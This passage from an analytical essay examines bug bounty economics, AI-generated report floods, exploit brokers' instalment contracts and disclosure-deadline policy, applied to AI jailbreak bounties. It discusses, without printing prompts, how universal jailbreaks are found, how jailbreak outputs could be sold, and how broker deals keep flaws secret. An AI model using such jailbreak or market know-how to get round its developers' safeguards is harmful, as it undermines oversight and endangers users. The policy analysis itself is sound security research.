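In the spring of 2020, when many people had lost their jobs or were on leave because of the pandemic, far more people searched for bugs on Bugcrowd, HackerOne's main rival, but the number of programs to search grew much less. Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues (2022), in *The Simple Economics of an External Shock*, compared March to May of each year from 2017 to 2021. Submissions rose from 21,157 in 2019 to 53,098 in 2020, and valid submissions rose from 9,525 to 25,864.

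Bugcrowd's programs normally pay only the first person to report a flaw. Valid reports nearly tripled between 2019 and 2020, but the share that earned money fell from 36 to 16 per cent, so the number of paid reports rose by only about a fifth, from about 3,400 to 4,100. The rest of the increase was mostly duplicates, many of them from newcomers, who at first could enter only the public programs. Average pay per valid report fell by two thirds, to $122. A year later, the people who had joined that spring made 89 per cent fewer submissions.

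For ordinary software, a duplicate report mostly wastes someone's time. A duplicate report of a dangerous finding is worse, because another person knows the flaw and has just learned they won't be paid for reporting it. A jailbreak bounty that draws many people to one model could produce many duplicates. Bugcrowd gives people who submit duplicates points, which improve their chances of being invited to a private program. An AI developer could offer them a small payment or shared credit on condition that they respect the embargo.

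### When searching becomes cheap

AI has since made it much easier to search for bugs, and even easier to appear to have done so. In May 2025 the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said he would instantly ban anyone who submitted "AI slop". In the post, which Willison (2025) reproduced, he wrote that the project had still not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help".

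Within a year AI tools were finding many real bugs. HackerOne announced that submissions had risen 76 per cent in a year, to a record in March 2026, and that the share it could confirm as exploitable had held steady at about 25 per cent. The announcement promoted a product that helps companies handle the surge, so HackerOne had a reason to emphasize the increase. But if the figures are right, a program that used to get 100 reports, 25 of them real, now gets 176, 44 of them real.

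A worthless report takes up a reviewer's time but poses no danger once it is discarded. When nobody has time to act on a real report, a working flaw stays in place and at least one outsider knows about it. A team that can fix 30 bugs a month could handle 25 real reports, but if it received 44, its backlog would grow by 14 every month, even if it perfectly filtered out the 132 worthless reports that arrived with them.

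GitHub, which hosts software projects, changed its bounty program twice in 2026 to discourage worthless reports. It first began requiring a working demonstration of harm and sending company merchandise instead of cash for reports that lead to a fix but show no significant risk. In July, it split its rewards into two tiers, with higher rates for an invited group (GitHub, 2026).

| Severity | Public program | Invited researchers |
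|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher can qualify for the higher rates with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. People get up to four submissions while they establish a track record.

The low public rates make sense when machines do the searching. Suppose an AI search costs $5 to run and has a one in 100 chance of finding a low-severity bug. At $1,000 a bug, the search earns $10 on average and is worth repeating, but at $250 it earns $2.50 and loses money. The elasticities from Google and HackerOne date from when people did most of the work, and the supply of low-severity reports may respond much more to price now.

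The drawback of GitHub's payment table is that newcomers get about a third of what regulars get for reporting a critical flaw. GitHub can add a bonus, but newcomers can't count on it. Google's pay rise worked partly because it attracted a few very productive newcomers. GitHub's table offers such researchers less for their first big finding, when they have the least reason to be loyal.

Some platforms, including ones that serve cryptocurrency projects, ask finders for a deposit and refund it if the report is valid. With a $50 deposit, someone who is right nine times out of ten would lose an average of $5 per report, while someone who forwards whatever a chatbot produces and is right one time in 100 would lose $49.50. Deposits work well as long as finders trust the reviewer to judge fairly, but honest experts who don't may stay away, which is the danger in the model by Oyama and colleagues.

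Automated review is another option. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes how the software company received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined, and built an AI system that assesses each one for about $2. The system's assessments match those of human reviewers 85 per cent of the time, so they would differ on about 200 of those reports. That may be tolerable if most of the 200 are minor bugs, but less so if one shows a model giving real help with a pathogen.

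In March 2026, Google's open-source bug bounty program began to require stronger proof for some reports, after AI tools had invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a bug (CSO Online, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). On October 1 it stopped accepting reports of flaws in its products, at least for now. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in early 2027 (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). The company had spent much of the year praising AI for making bug hunting easier (Keverenge, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, 2026).

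This program was one of the two comparison programs in Wang and colleagues' study, which together had received about 15 real bugs a month. Closing it to product flaws saves reviewers time but also turns away some real reports, which is riskier now than when finding the same flaws took an expert several weeks. If an outsider can find a flaw with a cheap AI tool, an attacker probably can too.

When reports are real but nobody has time to fix the flaws, better filters don't help, and a program has to buy fewer findings or pay for more fixes. Maillart and colleagues suggested cutting rewards during periods of overload. Google has done something like this for its Chrome browser, lowering some payouts, while raising the top reward for its Android phones. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* explains that the new rates favour flaws that automated tools struggle to find. The $1.5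 million is for an attack that takes over a Pixel phone, including its security chip, without any action by the owner, and keeps control of the device. SecurityWeek reported that Google still expects its total payments to rise in 2026, after a record $17.1 million in 2025.

Google also pays for repairs through its Patch Rewards Program, which covers security improvements to its open-source projects. It now directs people with open-source findings to that program or to its other bounty programs. A finder who can submit a fix along with a flaw reduces the maintainers' work instead of adding to it. AI developers can't copy this directly, since outsiders can't retrain a closed model, but they could pay extra for a test set or a filter that catches the reported jailbreak and its variants.

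Other programs have paused or closed. SecurityWeek reported that the Internet Bug Bounty had paused new submissions because of the volume of AI-assisted research. Splunk lists three more cases, including curl, which ended its paid bounty, but cautions that AI may not have caused every increase in reports.

### What carries over to AI red teaming

All this evidence concerns ordinary software, so applying it to AI red teaming is inference. The safest inference is that rewards steer skilled people towards whatever pays most. If a developer offers a large sum for universal jailbreaks that unlock help with biological weapons, and little for anything else, professional finders will concentrate on biology. That is what the developer wants if it can fix what they find, but otherwise it has directed the most capable finders towards the findings that would do the most harm if leaked.

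It is less clear that paying more for some subjects draws attention away from others. Bugs did not fall after July 2024 in Google's lowest tier, where rewards stayed the same, or in the comparison programs. Maillart and colleagues found that new programs draw people away from old ones, but Sridhar and Ng did not.

Excluding a subject probably deters researchers more than paying less for it. GitHub closes reports on its list of ineligible subjects as "Not Applicable", which can lower the sender's standing on HackerOne. GitHub also says it generally doesn't count prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that an AI model reads) as a breach of its security if the user chose to give the model that text. It calls research on such attacks "extremely valuable" but seldom pays for it, so people who hunt bugs for a living have less reason to do it.

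The scope of an AI bounty would presumably work the same way. Professionals would skip the excluded subjects and leave them to salaried staff, academics and anyone who happened to find a problem. Catastrophe scenarios would be neglected most, even without an explicit exclusion, because of the standard of proof. GitHub considers a report incomplete if it says a flaw "could lead to" harm but doesn't demonstrate it. That rule is a sensible way to handle large numbers of speculative bug reports, but the essay about hospitals that all depend on one model would fail it, however good the essay was.

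## Brokers who pay for secrecy

Bounty programs ask a finder to prove that a flaw matters so that somebody will fix it. Exploit brokers also ask for proof, but their customers lose what they paid for once anyone fixes the flaw, so a broker has to pay the finder to keep the flaw secret as well as to hand it over.

Much of the public evidence on how brokers pay for secrecy comes from the email archive of Hacking Team, which hackers released in July 2015. The Italian company sold surveillance software to governments and bought security flaws to get the software onto people's devices. In *Hacking Team*, Tsyrklevich (2015) used the emails to reconstruct the company's dealings with freelancers and brokers.

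### From price list to resale

A sale may start with a public price list. The broker Zerodium published the first detailed list in November 2015, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of market data. By 2019 it was offering up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone. Mark Dowd, who has long worked in the exploit trade, discussed that list on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. One of his slides had said that "up to" was "doing a lot of work". Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict, told Tech Monitor (2022) that listed prices are a poor guide to what brokers pay.

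Brokers and buyers settle the actual price in private. Netragard, an American broker, emailed its clients a catalogue of software flaws listed under code names. It asked $100,000 for STARLIGHT-MULHERN, an attack on Adobe's document reader, and Hacking Team paid $80,500.

Next the buyer tests the attack. Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, sold Hacking Team an attack on Flash, a browser add-on for video and animation, and gave the company three days to test it. Hacking Team offered to fly him to Milan to watch, but he let it test remotely. That exposed him to the kind of theft that worried Miller, but both sides hoped to trade again. When Hacking Team tested STARLIGHT-MULHERN, it found that the attack failed on the latest version of Windows. Netragard replied that the specification had never included that version, and the developer offered to add it for another $30,000.

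Brokers pay in instalments. Toropov got $20,000 of his $45,000 at once and was due $15,000 and $10,000 over the next two months, provided nobody patched the flaw. Netragard's contract split any price above $40,000 into one payment of half and two of a quarter, and reduced the total if someone patched the flaw before the last payment. The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018) describes the same split, at 30-day intervals, as typical of brokers.

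The broker then sells the flaw on. Drawing on interviews with people in the trade, *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) found that a flaw can pass through a chain of brokers before it reaches the end client. Brokers usually sell single components, while resellers bundle them with spyware, training and technical support. Middlemen take a cut. One broker, known as the Grugq, charged 15 per cent in 2012, according to the NATO Association of Canada. *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) argues that middlemen raise costs and erode trust between buyers and sellers.

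A long chain also makes it hard for finders to choose which side they supply. Netragard said it sold only to American buyers, but it knowingly supplied Hacking Team, which bought through an American company. Hacking Team's customers included the security services of Sudan and Ethiopia.

### Paid to stay quiet

Paying in instalments protects the buyer if a patch comes early. It also discourages the seller from selling the same flaw to others, since that would make discovery more likely, and gives the seller a reason not to tell the developer about the flaw.

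A broker might pay $100,000 for a flaw, with half up front and a quarter after each of the next two months. After the first payment, the seller would lose the remaining $50,000 if the developer learned of the flaw, so the seller has no financial reason to report it for a smaller bounty. A month later, the seller would lose $25,000. A bounty encourages prompt reporting instead, because a finder who waits earns nothing and may lose the whole reward if someone else reports first.

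After the last instalment, this seller could report the flaw and collect a bounty as well. Buyers can delay this by spreading payments over a longer period. In one contract that Hacking Team negotiated but apparently never completed, half the price was due at the start and the rest over four months. A seller who wants repeat business also has reason to stay quiet for longer.

Some sellers offer a warranty. Within a month of Toropov selling Hacking Team a third attack, a patch disabled it, and he replaced it for free with another that Adobe, the maker of Flash, didn't know about. A seller who gives this kind of warranty needs to keep a spare flaw unreported.

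Toropov and Hacking Team also benefited when Adobe fixed flaws incompletely. Two of his attacks used such similar flaws that Hacking Team worried one patch would stop both. He assured them that, in his experience, Adobe never found similar bugs. In April 2015 Adobe fixed one of the flaws but missed the other, which Hacking Team had bought in January 2014 and which stayed secret until the leak.

The end customer has reasons to use an attack sparingly. In *Netragard on exploit brokering*, Desautels, who runs Netragard, argues that fears about malware are absurd, because if a customer spread an attack widely, antivirus companies would capture it and the developer would fix the flaw. He meant this as reassurance, but an attack that customers use sparingly lasts longer, and everyone who runs the software remains exposed in the meantime. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing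 a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* describes an opposing pressure. Buyers can't be sure that a seller has kept an exclusive deal, so they may use an attack early for fear of losing it.

### What the prices buy

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* cites *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* (Dellago, Simpson and Woods, 2022) for an estimate that brokers' listed prices have risen by about 44 per cent a year, enough to double in less than two years. The compilation's own iPhone figures suggest a somewhat slower rise of about 35 per cent a year, from Zerodium's standard offer of $500,000 in 2015 to an offer of up to $7 million in 2024 from Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai.

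Developers have raised their bounties too. The table compares Crowdfense's 2024 list with the top rewards that Apple and Google have since announced.

| Target | Broker's top offer | Developer's top bounty, before bonuses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $7 million | $2 million (2025) | 3.5 |
| Android phone | $5 million | $1.5 million (2026, Google's Pixel only) | 3.3 |

These gaps are much smaller than the "orders of magnitude" that Wang and colleagues mention, though some newer offers are higher. In March 2025 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $4 million for an attack through the messaging app Telegram. That August a new company advertised $20 million for tools that could hack any smartphone. Buyers don't have to pay these advertised prices until someone delivers what they asked for.

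Brokers and developers also buy different things. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) describes Crowdfense's prices as payment for exclusive, working capability. The most expensive attacks work remotely and reliably, need no action by the victim and are hard to detect. A developer's bounty pays for evidence good enough to act on. *What Is a Bug Worth?* similarly distinguishes a defect, a proven way to use it, a complete attack built from several such parts, and access to a victim's data. Bounty programs mostly buy defects, whereas brokers buy the attacks or their parts. The extra $30,000 for a newer version of Windows shows how much of a broker's price can be payment for engineering work.

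Sellers charge more for exclusivity. Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale as for one that let him sell the flaw again. Another broker took only 20 per cent off for a non-exclusive sale, asking $84,000 instead of $105,000 for an attack on the Firefox browser. By these figures, exclusivity accounts for between a fifth and two thirds of the price. Exclusivity is worth little to a developer, which will soon fix the flaw and make it useless to everybody. A developer also has less reason to pay because much of the harm from an attack falls on its users.

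Market prices are therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a finding is. Pesoli and colleagues note that prices rise when products become harder to attack and can fall when flaws are plentiful. Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* finds that flaws in edge devices, such as the firewalls between an organization's network and the internet, are cheap for the access they give spies. If an AI developer based its rewards on what a broker would pay, it would offer little for a dangerous finding that was easy to make.

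It is also unclear how many finders compare prices. In *On Bounties and Boffins*, the security company Trail of Bits saw no evidence that researchers compare offers from bounty programs and offensive buyers, and considers the choice mostly a moral one. Toropov may be an exception. From 2011 he reported dozens of bugs to programs that pass them to developers, but his reports fell steeply towards the end of 2013, about when he began selling to Hacking Team. Tsyrklevich treats this as a possible sign of undisclosed sales. One freelancer's case is weak evidence about other finders, but a higher bounty might divert someone like him from selling to offensive buyers.

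### A stockpile that leaked

Brokers and their customers must keep unfixed flaws secret from thieves and from their own staff. Peter Williams was a general manager at Trenchant, a unit of the defence company L3Harris that made hacking tools for the US government and selected allies. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, he used his access to a secure network to steal at least eight components of such tools between about 2022 and 2025. He sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer.

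The department did not name the broker. CyberScoop reported that details read out in court pointed to Operation Zero, and Local 10's *Senior executive for Florida-based defense contractor sentenced in espionage case* (2026) says investigators identified its head as the buyer. Williams signed several contracts, each with an initial payment and further periodic payments for support, which are another way to keep a seller loyal after delivery.

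In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* gives the agreed price as up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and his employer's loss as $35 million. Local 10 reported that he had received $1.3 million, or about $160,000 per component. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* compares the per-component figure with Operation Zero's 2023 offer of $20 million to show how far brokers exaggerate. The comparison is unfair because the offer was for a complete attack on a phone, while Williams sold parts.

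Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices, and that attackers had probably used them against many victims. If Trenchant had told the software's developers about the flaws, the developers' fixes would have made the tools useless to Operation Zero and to Trenchant's own customers. A government that buys flaws and keeps them secret accepts the risk that someone will steal them. The case can't show how large that risk is, because undetected thefts don't reach court.

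The Hacking Team archive leaked in a different way, but with a similar result. It exposed two Flash flaws that the company had bought from Toropov, and Adobe learned of them at the same time as anyone else who read the archive.

### Draining the market

Some buyers pay for flaws to get them fixed. They report the flaws to the developer and meanwhile sell protection to their subscribers. In Kannan and Telang's model, such companies have a reason to leak the flaws.

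In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2012) used two years of security alerts to study flaws that came through these markets. They found that attacks spread less widely, the risk of exploitation was lower and there were fewer attempts. This is evidence against the fear that leaks would cancel the benefit of paying finders. A less favourable 2008 version of the study found that the markets delayed attacks and reduced the number of alerts, but did not make flaws less likely to be exploited eventually. The two versions may measure risk differently, since a delay lowers the risk on any given day even if the attack still comes. The flaws sold to these programs may also differ from the rest in ways that affect how attackers use them.

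Criminal markets show the opposite association. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) studied one such market and found that trading activity was strongly correlated with the likelihood that attackers would use a flaw. This may be partly because criminals trade flaws they already expect to be useful.

Defenders can also try to find the flaws that brokers' customers already hold. Researchers at MIT and Harvard worked with HackerOne on a system dynamics model of the market that simulated how stocks of flaws grow and shrink as attackers and defenders search. The fastest way to shrink the attackers' stockpile depended on how often the two sides find the same flaws. Paying more people to search helped, especially with new software, but giving defenders better tools helped more.

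For example, suppose a program has 1,000 undisclosed flaws and attackers hold 50 of them. If defenders find 100 flaws at random, about five should be from the attackers' stockpile. Finding 200 would raise that to about ten. But if better tools make each stockpiled flaw four times as likely to turn up as any other flaw, defenders who find 100 would get about 17 from the stockpile. They would also have half as many flaws to fix as if they had found 200.

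HackerOne gives no figures in its account of the model, so it is hard to judge how much better tools would have to be. It also concedes that many people who sell to governments say they find most flaws without tools. Netragard's catalogue advertised some flaws as unreachable by fuzzing, which automatically tests a program with huge numbers of odd inputs. Sellers had good reason to prefer such flaws, because defenders were less likely to stumble on them. Tools that find only the easy bugs would not uncover this part of the stockpile.

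AI tools may do better, since they can read code much as a human auditor does. Pesoli and colleagues cite Mozilla's report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model identified 271 of the bugs fixed in version 150 of Firefox, 180 of them serious. Any that a broker had for sale are now worthless, but we can't tell from the count how many were, and attackers can use similar tools to find replacements.

### Do people sell jailbreaks?

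Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount Anthropic's argument that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report a jailbreak, a malicious researcher may have an incentive to sell it on a black market. This is a prediction about incentives, not a record of sales. They also cite evidence of misuse. The terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains members in jailbreaking, and Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their attacks. These cases show demand for what jailbreaks unlock, but not necessarily for buying them, since people can write their own or copy free ones. Better evidence of a market would be records like Hacking Team's emails, which include a buyer, a price and a delivery date.

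A trade in jailbreaks could also be hard to recognize, because someone with a working jailbreak could keep the prompt secret and sell the answers. An investigator who looked only for people selling prompts would miss these sales. Selling answers would also avoid Arrow's paradox, because the customer never sees the prompt. i-Soon, a Chinese contractor, did something similar when it charged $10,000 to $75,000 for access to an email inbox without having to hand over its methods.

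Jailbreaks seem a poor product for a broker in most cases. They are plentiful. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. They also may not last long, since each use gives the developer a chance to notice and fix them. A buyer who is content with a slightly weaker model can download an open-weight one and remove its safeguards. These points matter less when only the strongest model can do what the buyer wants. Paying in instalments would also work well for jailbreaks, since the buyer could check every morning whether the prompt still worked.

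Cryptographic weaknesses like those Anthropic and OpenAI found would suit a broker far better, because operators need months or years to replace the affected systems and a government could quietly use the method until they did. Employees with access to the details, as Williams was at Trenchant, would be best placed to sell such a finding. A public bounty does little to reduce that risk, which depends on how many people inside a company can see the finding.

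A catastrophe scenario would be hard to sell on these terms. Its author has no working attack for the buyer to test, and can't stop someone else from having the same idea. Someone who doesn't report a scenario privately is more likely to publish it than to sell it, and the same is true of many jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find jailbreaks already post them on X.

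## How long a finding should stay secret

Exploit brokers pay finders to keep a flaw secret for as long as possible, but a finder who reports it to the developer must decide how long to wait before publishing. If the finder publishes at once, attackers get a working method before anyone has a fix. If the finder waits until the developer is ready, the developer can take as long as it likes, and someone hostile may find the same flaw first. The usual compromise is a deadline, after which the finder publishes whether or not the flaw is fixed.

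### Why deadlines speed up repairs

A developer that leaves a flaw unfixed bears only part of the harm, so it has less reason to hurry than its users would like. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled this problem in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a public body such as CERT/CC decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the developer, knowing the date, decides when to release a patch. The developer typically patches later than would be best for society. The public body can improve the outcome by shortening the period of secrecy, which pushes the developer to patch sooner.

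In the model, more time doesn't always produce a better patch. The best deadline is shorter when some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the faulty feature, because publication tells them what to switch off. This benefit is small for a jailbreak, since the public can't protect itself against one.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested part of this against real patches in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They found that developers released patches faster once a flaw was public, and faster for severe flaws. A deadline also relies on the prospect of publicity speeding them up, since a patch that arrives just after publication still leaves users exposed for a while.

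### The chance that someone else finds it

Secrecy only protects people while nobody hostile has the flaw. Suppose other searchers find a given flaw at a constant rate of *r* per month. The chance that at least one of them has found it by month *T* is:

1 − *e*^(−*rT*)

The table works this out for a slow rate and a fast one. Both rates are illustrations, not estimates.

| Length of secrecy | *r* = 0.005 a month | *r* = 0.2 a month |
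|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5% | 18% |
| 2 months | 1.0% | 33% |
| 3 months | 1.5% | 45% |
| 1 year | 6% | 91% |

Cutting an embargo from three months to one lowers the chance of rediscovery by 1 percentage point at the slow rate and by 27 points at the fast rate.

In 2017 two teams tried to measure rediscovery. Ablon and Bogart, at RAND, checked how many of the flaws behind a private collection of exploits had since become public. Herr, Schneier and Morris searched records of flaws in browsers and other popular software for those that more than one person had reported, and their estimate was considerably higher.

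Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the teams' data. Stockpile studies lean toward low rediscovery rates, partly because people who stockpile exploits prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. These studies also miss any rediscovery that doesn't lead to publication, such as when an attacker finds the same flaw and says nothing. Bug records lean toward high rates because they cover software that many people search with similar tools. Each estimate may have been about right for its own kind of flaw. A jailbreak that hundreds of hobbyists could stumble on is more like the flaws in the bug records.

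One of the Flash flaws that Toropov sold to Hacking Team stayed secret for 18 months, until the company's archive leaked. At the fast rate, a flaw would last that long less than 3 per cent of the time, and at the slow rate about 91 per cent. But this is one flaw, and someone else may have found it and also kept it secret.

The rediscovery rate also depends on how many people are searching and how well. When the pandemic brought many more people to Bugcrowd's programs in 2020, most of the extra valid reports were duplicates. AI tools can have the same effect without more people searching. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year. She expects attackers to benefit as well, and warns of a greater risk that several parties find the same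 bug. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports more rediscovery as models improve. Neither source quantifies the increase in rediscovery, so its size is unclear.

Open-source maintainers have noticed the change too. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes fixing a flaw in a web library. Minutes after he made the proposed fix public, his server logs showed strangers probing for that exact bug. He then found that his own AI agents could work out the attack from a rough idea of the bug. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, discusses private reports in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. He used to tell new colleagues that they owed prompt replies and credit to anyone who reported a flaw privately, because that person was offering rare insight and secrecy. He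 now thinks neither the insight nor the secrecy is worth much, since attackers can ask their own AI model.

### Choosing a length

A small model shows how the rediscovery rate changes the best deadline. It assumes that everyone who rediscovers the flaw is hostile. By a deadline of *T* months, the average time for which such a person has held the flaw, counting zero when nobody found it, is:

*T* − (1 − *e*^(−*rT*)) / *r*

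The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each month that attackers secretly use a flaw does 100 units of harm. Publishing the flaw before it is fixed also does 100 units, because every attacker learns of it at once. Developers who meet the deadline fix the flaw on the last day. Thirty per cent of developers miss a one-month deadline, 10 per cent miss a two-month deadline and 5 per cent miss a three-month deadline.

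| Deadline | Harm from missed deadlines | Secret use, *r* = 0.005 | Total | Secret use, *r* = 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 30 | 0.2 | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| 2 months | 10 | 1 | 11 | 35 | 45 |
| 3 months | 5 | 2 | 7 | 74 | 79 |

Three months is the best of these deadlines when rediscovery is slow, and one month is best when it is fast. With fast rediscovery, though, two months becomes the better choice if half of developers miss the one-month deadline instead of 30 per cent, because the one-month total then rises to 59.

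It also matters how many rediscoverers are hostile. If only one in ten is, the relevant rate falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Deadlines of two and three months then tie at about 14 units, and a one-month deadline is much worse at 31. Project Zero and Anthropic know most about rediscovery by people like themselves, who report what they find. The case for short deadlines depends on attackers finding the same flaws, which is harder to observe. Madhavapeddy's server logs come closer to showing this, but the probes they recorded came after he had shown the fix in public.

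### The November 2026 changes

In November 2026, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines within four days of each other. Project Zero had been giving developers up to 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days for users to install the patch. Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to find flaws in other people's software, had also allowed 90 days. The table shows the new rules, based on Silvanovich for Project Zero and *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* for Anthropic.

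| Rule | Project Zero | Anthropic, from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days now, 60 from February 2, 2027, 30 from January 3, 2028 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others |
| Extra time | No grace period | Up to 14 days if the developer is making progress |
| Flaws already under attack | Google's separate policy applies | 7 days, with 7 more on request |
| Wait after a patch | None | Usually 30 days before full technical details |

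The date on which Google's Project Zero publishes a bug no longer depends on whether a fix exists. Its staff often had to write to a developer several times to agree on whether a bug was fixed, and with several new bugs a week they could not keep doing so. A fixed date also rewards developers for releasing patches quickly. Under the 90-day rule, a developer that releases a patch on day 10 gives its users 80 days to install it before Google publishes, while one that waits until day 89 gives them one day.

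Those 80 days may be less safe than they look. Silvanovich argues that attackers with AI tools can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details after a patch creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still plans to withhold them for 30 days to give users time to update. The two policies seem to address different attackers. Someone skilled, or with a strong model, can work from the patch alone, but less capable attackers, presumably a shrinking group, might need the written explanation.

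The policies also differ on severity. Anthropic gives developers less time to fix worse flaws. Silvanovich objects that severity affects how much damage a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. The small model above supports her, since making a flaw ten times as harmful multiplies every total in the table by ten and leaves the best deadline unchanged. Anthropic's rule makes sense if developers drop other work to fix severe flaws, as Arora and colleagues' evidence suggests they do, because fewer would then miss a short deadline. However, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is, so a maintainer can gain 15 days by rating a high-severity flaw as medium.

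### Objections from the people who do the fixing

Project Zero consulted the developers it reports the most flaws to. They worried most that cutting the deadline immediately would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while developers were still learning to work faster. They also warned that engineers would fix flaws with deadlines before worse flaws without them, and that a developer who could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline in steps over about 14 months. In terms of the model, it is betting that the share of developers who miss a 30-day deadline will fall by 2028.

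A deadline can make a developer assign more people to security, but it doesn't help a volunteer who has no staff. The team in the earlier example, which could fix 30 bugs a month and received 44, would eventually miss 14 deadlines every month, and a longer deadline would only delay when that began. Anthropic acknowledges that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include a patch or workaround where it can, and to agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project.

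Valsorda thinks secrecy matters much less than it did. He says the hard part is now working out which reports are real, and that outsiders can't help much unless the maintainers already trust them. For a maintainer in his position, a 30-day deadline on a false report is a burden with no benefit. This may be less of a problem with Project Zero and Anthropic, whose researchers confirm their findings before reporting them.

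That confirmation takes time, and the deadline doesn't include it. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, and its staff had reviewed about 6,000. The 30-day deadline starts when Anthropic reports a flaw, so at that pace a real flaw near the back of the remaining 23,000 could stay secret for almost two years before the 30 days began. Anyone with a similar model could find it during that time. To shorten this delay, Anthropic would have to review faster or send unreviewed findings to maintainers who agree to take them, as its new scanning service does.

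Anthropic has also let some deadlines pass. When it announced the new policy, some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still not public, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. If a finder does this often, developers will stop believing its deadlines, which is an argument for Project Zero's automatic rule.

The case for a short embargo is stronger for a jailbreak on a model that the developer runs on its own servers than for most software flaws, because a fix reaches every user at once and other people are likely to find similar jailbreaks. If the method also works on competitors' models, the embargo has to last until every affected developer has acted. When the embargo ends, the finder should be free to publish the method but not any dangerous text in the report, which they never have a reason to publish.

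### When no fix is coming

A publication deadline works by threatening harm that the developer can avoid by fixing the flaw in time. If nobody can fix the flaw, the threat achieves nothing, and publishing on day 90 does as much damage as publishing on day one, so no publication date is safe. Permanent secrecy isn't safe either, because someone else may find the flaw. At a rediscovery rate of 0.02 a month, the chance that someone has done so reaches 70 per cent after five years.

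Both policies allow exceptions. Project Zero has occasionally made them, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. Anthropic will negotiate a schedule for flaws that are in critical infrastructure or require a change to a technical standard. These exceptions are based on the assumption that a repair will come eventually, but there may never be one for an open model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded, or for many catastrophe scenarios.

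The finder then needs to judge instead whether a warning would help the people at risk more than it would help attackers. The hospitals in the earlier example could buy paper forms as soon as they heard about the danger. If the finding is a method of getting weapons advice out of an open-weight model, the public could do very little with a warning, while attackers could use the method immediately. An indefinite non-disclosure agreement would keep both findings secret despite this difference.

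Often the finder can separate the warning from the method and publish only the warning, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic findings.

### Announcing a danger and hiding the method

The finding stayed secret for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the US government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government systems, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

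In a warning published on December 2, NSA (2026) told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The warning cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately, but named no algorithms. A day later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had heard about the discovery through classified channels, confirmed that it was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement after consulting the government on what to disclose and when. They are withholding both the methods and the dates of the discoveries, and have set no date for publishing either.

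An ordinary deadline would not have worked here because the repair will take years in some places. NSA notes that some hardware has built-in cryptography that is difficult or impossible to update, so owners may have to replace the devices. It also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Even after every operator has moved to the new standards, the method might still decrypt messages recorded in 2026, so the earliest safe date for publishing it depends on how long those messages matter.

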